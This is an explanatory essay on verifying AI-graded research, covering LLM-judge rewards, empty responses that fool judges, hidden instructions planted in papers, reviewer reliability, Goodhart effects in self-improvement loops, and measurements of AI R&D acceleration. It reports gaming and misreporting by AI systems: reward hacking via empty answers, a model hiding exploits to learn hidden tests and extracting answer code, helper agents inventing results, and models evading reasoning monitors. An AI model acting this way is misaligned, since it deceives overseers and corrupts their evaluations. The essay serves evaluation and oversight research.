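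## Checking research that is graded by AI

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on problems where a benchmark could score the results. But no benchmark can measure whether an idea deserves a month of work, or whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion, so some developers use a language model to judge these questions. For example, an agent might propose 200 ideas, and a model judge might choose ten to test, review the resulting papers, and pick the best three as training examples for the next agent, all before a person reads anything.

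### How a judge produces a score

Some judges, such as reward models trained on people's choices between answers, output a number directly. Others write a critique and a grade, and a program extracts the grade from the text. Liu and colleagues find that judges who write critiques are often better at choosing among answers to reasoning problems, but usually take longer.

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a quicker method. The judge reads a smaller model's solution to a mathematics problem and has to answer "Yes" or "No". The training program takes the probabilities of those two words and, in the simplest setting, calculates

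$$\text{reward} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The full method can exaggerate or shrink the difference between the two probabilities, and it sets low rewards to zero. Training then uses the reward to change the smaller model's weights, so the judge is part of a reward channel.

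Training on a strong judge's rewards worked about as well as training on true answers, and it did better as Shen and colleagues added more problems without an answer key. They got the best results by combining the two kinds of training, partly because the true answers kept training on the judge's rewards stable.

The judge's performance also depended on how it was asked to grade. In a test before training, Qwen3-8B as a judge scored 88 out of 100 on a set of school mathematics problems when it gave yes-or-no verdicts, and 74.5 when it used a rubric.

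### Empty answers that pass

A judge that does well on ordinary answers can still fail badly during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the correct answer and the trained model's response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. The reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The trained model ended up writing fewer than 30 tokens, typically a stock phrase announcing a solution with no solution after it, and the judge kept answering yes.

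Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table compares how often the judges accepted these responses with how well they agreed with people about ordinary answers. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst case |
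|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained to resist | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

OpenAI's o1 accepted 6% of the empty responses on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12%. Newer judges may do better, but the difference between testing on ordinary answers and testing on empty responses matters for any judge. The ordinary answers came from a model that was trying to solve the problems, so they probably included few empty responses. Training makes whatever the judge accepts more common, even if it was rare at first. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 88% of the empty responses, so a model would have to solve more than 88% of the problems to get more reward from real solutions than from empty responses. Liu and colleagues also warn that a judge's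 accuracy on a test may not predict how well it works as a source of reward.

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion weights best balanced accuracy and resistance, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses. A possible reason, described in the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), is that judges may solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, and larger models do this more.

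Zhao and colleagues' results fit that explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, which a judge often needs to see to mark the answers, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable fix either, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

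Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were not among the added sentences. A model trained against such a judge might still find a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues also suggest studying phrases at the end of an answer, such as those in which a model appears to check its own work.

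An empty response is specification gaming, because it exploits the judge's mistake without changing how the judge works.

### Length, style and hidden instructions

Researchers have also found that model judges tend to favour long answers, confident wording and writing in their own style. Showing that these preferences are mistakes is harder, because a longer answer may be better. Suppose a judge gives long papers an average of 7 out of 10 and short papers an average of 5. A tester could check whether the judge is rewarding length itself by padding the short papers without adding content and seeing whether their scores rise.

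A judge's preference for its own style needs a different test, because the papers it prefers may be the better ones. The tester could ask experts to score the same papers without telling them which model wrote each one. If the judge ranks its own model's papers higher than the experts do, that is evidence of bias.

A paper can also contain instructions to the judge, perhaps placed where a human reader would not notice them. The judge reads them in the same input as the paper, and they can change its verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reviews successful attacks of this kind. Hidden instructions are closer to tampering than empty answers are, because they interfere with how the judge arrives at a score.

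### Comparing AI reviewers with people

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, first released in 2024, proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and has a language model review them. Sakana reported that this reviewer scored papers almost as well as people, and that it gave some of the system's papers scores high enough for acceptance at a leading conference.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three papers by a later version of the system entered blind review by people at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

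But matching human reviewers is a low standard. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues add that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Suppose two committees review the same 100 papers and each accepts 25, with about half of the accepted papers in common. The committees then make the same decision on about 75 papers. A program that rejected every paper would also agree with either committee on 75. An AI reviewer can therefore agree with people as often as they agree with each other without being able to recognise a good paper. To rule this out, a developer has to check separately how many good papers the reviewer accepts and how many bad ones it rejects.

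Acceptances can also mislead because AI-written papers are cheap to produce. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer could submit many papers and report only those that were accepted.

### Two papers judged by people who knew the answer

Kirgis and colleagues used a more demanding test. They gave the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on using the model, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

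The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on data for tables had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

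Each agent could also get AI reviews while it worked. One reviewer was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. Its usual verdict was "Weak Reject", milder than the experts' "Reject" and "Strong Reject". It found many of the same flaws as the experts, but listed the most serious ones, such as hand-picked data, among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

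An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other AI reviewers disagreed. Asking several reviewers raises the chance of getting a favourable verdict. If each review of a bad paper independently has a 10% chance of recommending acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten reviews will recommend it.

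These results don't show how accurate the AI reviewers were. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, because both papers were bad, the reviewer that always rejected them may have been recognising poor work or may simply reject everything. The study covered only two questions. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in much the same ways.

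Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped those claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. A paper can still be bad research even if it reports its results honestly.

### When a verdict becomes a reward

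The AI reviews in this study were only run-time scores, but they would have had other effects if a developer had used them differently.

| Use of the verdict | What a mistaken "accept" does | Reward channel? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads it and revises its paper | The agent may keep a weak approach | No |
| A laboratory decides to publish the paper | Readers may believe a false result | No |
| A laboratory decides to pursue the idea | The laboratory may waste money and time | No, unless the choice also affects which agent survives |
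| A developer trains an agent on accepted papers | Later versions write more papers like the bad one | Yes |
| A developer keeps the agent with the best reviews | The agent that suits the judge's mistakes may survive | Yes |

A proposal for training the next model is harder to classify. If a judge approves a new training method and the laboratory uses it, the verdict affects the next model's weights. But that doesn't necessarily make the next model more likely to write proposals the judge likes. The method might only improve its arithmetic, for example. If the laboratory also trained the model on the approved proposals, the verdict would become a reward for writing such proposals.

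### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Model judges also produce statistics about research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as the level where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The ratings draw on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August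 was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas reached AL5.

These levels describe who did the work, not how good it was, so the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would probably reach AL4 even for papers that the experts rejected.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. That risk is a reason to suspect bias, but not evidence of it. If the staff who did the work rated the same records and gave Claude less credit than the model did, that might be evidence of bias.

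A constant bias towards Claude would not easily explain the rise. Suppose 40% of the work in February was really at AL3, and the rating model sometimes rated AL3 work as AL4. The index was below 1% that month, so the model must have made this mistake on fewer than one in 40 of those tasks. The same error rate would add only about two points to August's 26%. A bias that changed could explain more of the rise, for example if Anthropic switched to a different rating model or staff began recording Claude's contributions more fully.

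The share can also rise without Claude taking over anyone's work. In an index that counts tasks, Claude's share rises from 1% to 26% if people keep leading 99 tasks while Claude goes from leading 1 to leading 35.

Some outside evidence makes a large role for Claude more believable. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. This finding does not confirm the 26%, because the speed of progress is different from the share of work that Claude leads. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses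 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Outside reviewers can still reach a different verdict from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

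Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like the index. These evaluators could test the ratings by taking a random sample of records from both months and hiding the dates and any mention of Claude. Staff and another company's model would then rate the sample. Rating all the records with the same model would show whether a change of rater had contributed to the rise.

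Claude gets no reward from a published statistic, even if the statistic is wrong. The index would become part of a reward channel if Anthropic used it to choose between versions of Claude, for example by keeping the version with the highest share of AL4 ratings. An agent could then make Anthropic more likely to keep its version by exaggerating its contribution in the work records.

Automated verdicts also determine which of the agents' work people at Anthropic look at. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. These numbers don't show what the system missed, so someone would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

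### Proof checkers and repeatable measurements

A proof checker, such as Lean, leaves much less room for persuasion. The researcher writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step follows from fixed rules, so confident wording and extra length do not help.

Someone still has to check that the theorem means what the researcher intended. Suppose an agent has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If it instead states and proves the trivial theorem that every such number is the sum of two whole numbers, the checker will accept the proof. A person can catch this by reading the theorem, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

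Simpler checkers can make more mistakes than a model judge. On a public test of answer grading, Zhao and colleagues found that a program that compares answers by fixed rules was right 67% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 94%. Fixed rules can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. In training, though, a program that sometimes rejects correct answers may do less harm than a judge that accepts a blank space, because the model can't earn reward from the program by writing nothing.

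Other researchers can check an experiment by running its code again, with fresh data where possible. This can expose invented numbers and lucky results, but it can't establish that the experiment was worth doing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied a script to reproduce every result in their papers, but running it would not have fixed the hand-picked data. The reviewers recognised that problem because they had spent months on the same questions. Even so, a thorough review took them days, so the study covered only two papers.

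## Telling a capability gain from a higher score

Experts need days to review a single paper, but an automated loop can produce a new version of a model or program in hours. If each version only has to beat the last one's score, scores could keep rising after the systems have stopped getting better. The argument that self-improvement will stall in this way has three premises:

1. The loop keeps whatever scores best.
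2. Inflating the score is cheaper than improving the system.
3. No independent check intervenes.

If all three are true, the loop accumulates versions that are good at getting high scores but no better than their parents at designing a successor, so the gains don't build on each other.

The first premise is roughly true of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's automated researchers. But a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidates can still make progress, because some of them really are better. How much progress it makes depends on the errors in the score.

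### Picking the best of 100

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a model. The true gains, $V$, follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two-thirds of the changes move the model's ability by less than a point. The test adds an error, $X$, which is independent of the true gain and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer sees only the sum, $V + X$.

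The standard deviation of the measured gains is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$$

On average, the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning change therefore has a measured gain of about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 points. True gains account for a fifth of the variance (1 out of 1 + 4), so on average a fifth of the winner's measured gain, about 1.1 points, is real, and the other 4.5 points are error.

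A gain of 1.1 is still worth having, since the average change gains nothing. With a perfect test, the developer would have found a change that gains 2.5. The developer can get closer to that by trying more changes or testing each one better.

| Changes tried | Tests of each change | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4, averaged | 3.5 | 1.8 |

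Running four tests on each of 100 changes and averaging the results works slightly better than testing 10,000 changes once each, and the reported score is much more accurate. This holds only if the four tests have unrelated errors. If an exploit inflates the score on one test and the developer runs that test four times, the average is as wrong as a single result.

### When one error can be enormous

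Normally distributed errors slow the loop but don't stop it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a different kind of error can remove the gain altogether. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much less rare than in a normal distribution. Suppose a change has a measured gain of 10. With the normal error above, a true gain of 2 with an error of 8 is about 12 times as likely as no true gain with an error of 10, because an error of 10 is so much less likely than an error of 8. Now suppose the likelihood of a large error is inversely proportional to the cube of its size. An error of 10 is then about half as likely as an error of 8, while a true gain of 2 is still only 14% as likely as no true gain. No true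 gain with an error of 10 is therefore nearly four times as likely as a true gain of 2 with an error of 8.

With this heavy-tailed error, changes that measure 10 have an average true gain of about 0.3, and changes that measure 100 have an average of about 0.03. With the normal error, the averages would be 2 and 20. Kwa and colleagues prove the general version:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

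As the developer demands a higher score $t$, the average true gain of the changes that reach it falls back to the average of all changes, which here is zero. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true gain and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is thin enough and true gains have no upper limit, the average true gain provably grows without limit instead.

A working exploit behaves like a heavy-tailed error in the score. Most changes don't tamper with the test and shift the score by a point or two, but one that switches off a check can add 50 points.

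The same paper casts doubt on the common safeguard of penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model very rarely writes a response that the grader wrongly scores at 1,000. If training raises the frequency of such responses to 1%, the average reward goes up by about 10 while 99% of responses stay as they were. A developer who measured only how far the model had moved might notice little change.

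Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary model-written responses looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors have thin tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, and that error and true quality are probably not independent in practice. Many benchmark scores also stop at 100%, so the error in them can't be unlimited.

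### Repeating the loop

A maximum score can stall the loop in another way. Suppose a version can score at most 20 points above the starting version, and each new version inherits its parent's errors along with its real improvements, as the agents descended from Agent 114 would inherit a program without markers. With the normal errors from the first example, the score rises by 5.6 points a round and reaches the maximum in the fourth round, but only about 4 of the 20 points reflect real improvement. After that, the best candidates all tie, so the loop can't use the score to choose between them. Majority-vote training had a similar problem when all of a model's answers agreed.

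Suppose instead that the developer uses a fresh test every round, with errors unrelated to the earlier tests' errors. Each winner's score is still 4.5 points too high, but the next test doesn't repeat that error, so the errors don't accumulate. The loop can run for about 13 rounds before its winners start reaching the maximum score, and by then it has made more than 14 points of real progress.

The difference is clearer with an exploit worth 20 points. With only one test, the exploit raises the loop's score to the maximum in a single round without any true gain. A fresh test on which the exploit doesn't work reveals the lack of gain immediately.

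A fresh test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a loop that keeps selecting on its results also selects for its errors. Choosing between two finalists introduces much less of this error than choosing among 100 candidates, since the better of two averages only about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. A developer can therefore use a cheap test for the search and save a good one for the final decision.

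### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

The second premise, that inflating a score is easier than improving at the task, depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini rewrote its tests on hard problems but not on easier ones. Cheating is therefore likely to distort scores most on the longest and hardest tasks, which matter most when evaluators try to find the limits of a new model.

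This happened when METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. To calculate this horizon, METR times people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

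METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
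|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 80% if they count as successes. Tasks of that length therefore fall within the model's horizon unless cheating counts as failure.

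METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and takes the estimate far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on METR having recognised the cheating, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

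METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on how fast capabilities had been rising. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A developer who chose between two models by comparing their horizons could easily keep the one that cheated more if every pass counted, including those gained by cheating. The horizon has no fixed maximum, so an error in it can be very large.

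### Gains that survive an outside check

Loops can make real gains when their score is hard to fake. Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated search for faster ways to train a small model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The search made about 700 attempts overnight and kept 20, which together cut the training time by 11%. Anyone can check that result by rerunning the training and timing it. Each change saved only about 0.6% on average, so some may have been luck, but the improvements also held on a model twice as deep, which served as a fresh test.

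Outside checks also show where the gains are smaller. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

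Estimates from real work are lower than those from benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls steadily with task length, the October rates imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's lowest estimate for Sol, made in June, was more than five times as long.

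Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. The two kinds of measurement are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI's staff choose what to give their agents and may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's data support Naam on the size of the gap, but they also show a real gain, since the success rate doubled.

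### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If self-improvement had stalled behind inflated scores, better models would not be speeding up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong that effect has to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their basic model, the condition is

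$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. $\dot A$ is how fast $A$ improves, and $C$ is model capability. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second term is the effect of a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms.

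Suppose the first term is 0.6 and the two elasticities in the loop are 0.5 and 0.6. The total is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9, so AI helps but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. If models become more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the total becomes 1.08 and the acceleration sustains itself.

Only real ability can serve as $C$ in this loop. A model that has learned to delete markers or rewrite tests gets a higher score, but it doesn't find better algorithms. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, which is above 1 if improvements compound from one development cycle to the next and below 1 if they fade. Suppose each point of real improvement leads to changes that score 1.5 points in the next cycle. If all of that gain is real, the number is 1.5 and improvements compound. If only 60% is real, the number is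 0.9, and someone who read only the scores would wrongly expect an acceleration. Each cycle would still bring real improvement, but less than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, less than the factor of about 4 that the condition requires. They conclude that the acceleration wasn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback was getting stronger. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

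They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Models might improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and slowly at everything else. Those gains would be real, but a developer would be wrong to assume that the models had improved as much at other work.

Estimates for Anthropic have risen since. METR (2026) contributed a preliminary evaluation, based on five tasks and other evidence, to the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. According to thezvi, the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

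The public evidence in METR's longer November study, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. That index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

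METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the index's growth, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher number from employees using the best internal model, who said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, but both numbers could be right if AI helps with only part of the work. If half of a project goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would only go twice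 as fast.

These findings count against the claim that inflated scores have already stalled AI development, since a model that had only learned to please its graders would not have helped Anthropic's researchers this much. The findings don't refute the argument itself, because its third premise is false at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and check much of it. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to grade, which Rodriguez considers the biggest caveat to METR's result.

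### What checks cost and how late they arrive

METR's study took 11 weeks, about 15 interviews and a great deal of Anthropic staff time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least one of them while METR was still working on the study. A developer that waited for a review like this before starting each new model would have to slow down considerably.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

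Even a prompt check can leave a decision depending on a small difference. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, it said the speedup was less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. METR's interval is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything.

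The amount of work to check is growing too. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Checking each of those agent days for an hour would take up most of a researcher's working day. Agents are not yet good at building the checks themselves. They succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments to train or evaluate models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs.

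A check can also lose its value as models change. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because a developer that catches overt cheating would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's next models give some grounds for that concern. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

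A fall in detected cheating is ambiguous unless the developer also measures how much cheating the monitor misses. The developer can plant known cases of cheating among the records and count how many the monitor finds. If it catches 45 of 50 planted cases and flags 27 real ones, the true number of real cases is probably about 30. If it catches only 10 of the 50, the same 27 flags suggest about 135. This method can't measure how often the monitor misses a kind of cheating that nobody thought to plant.
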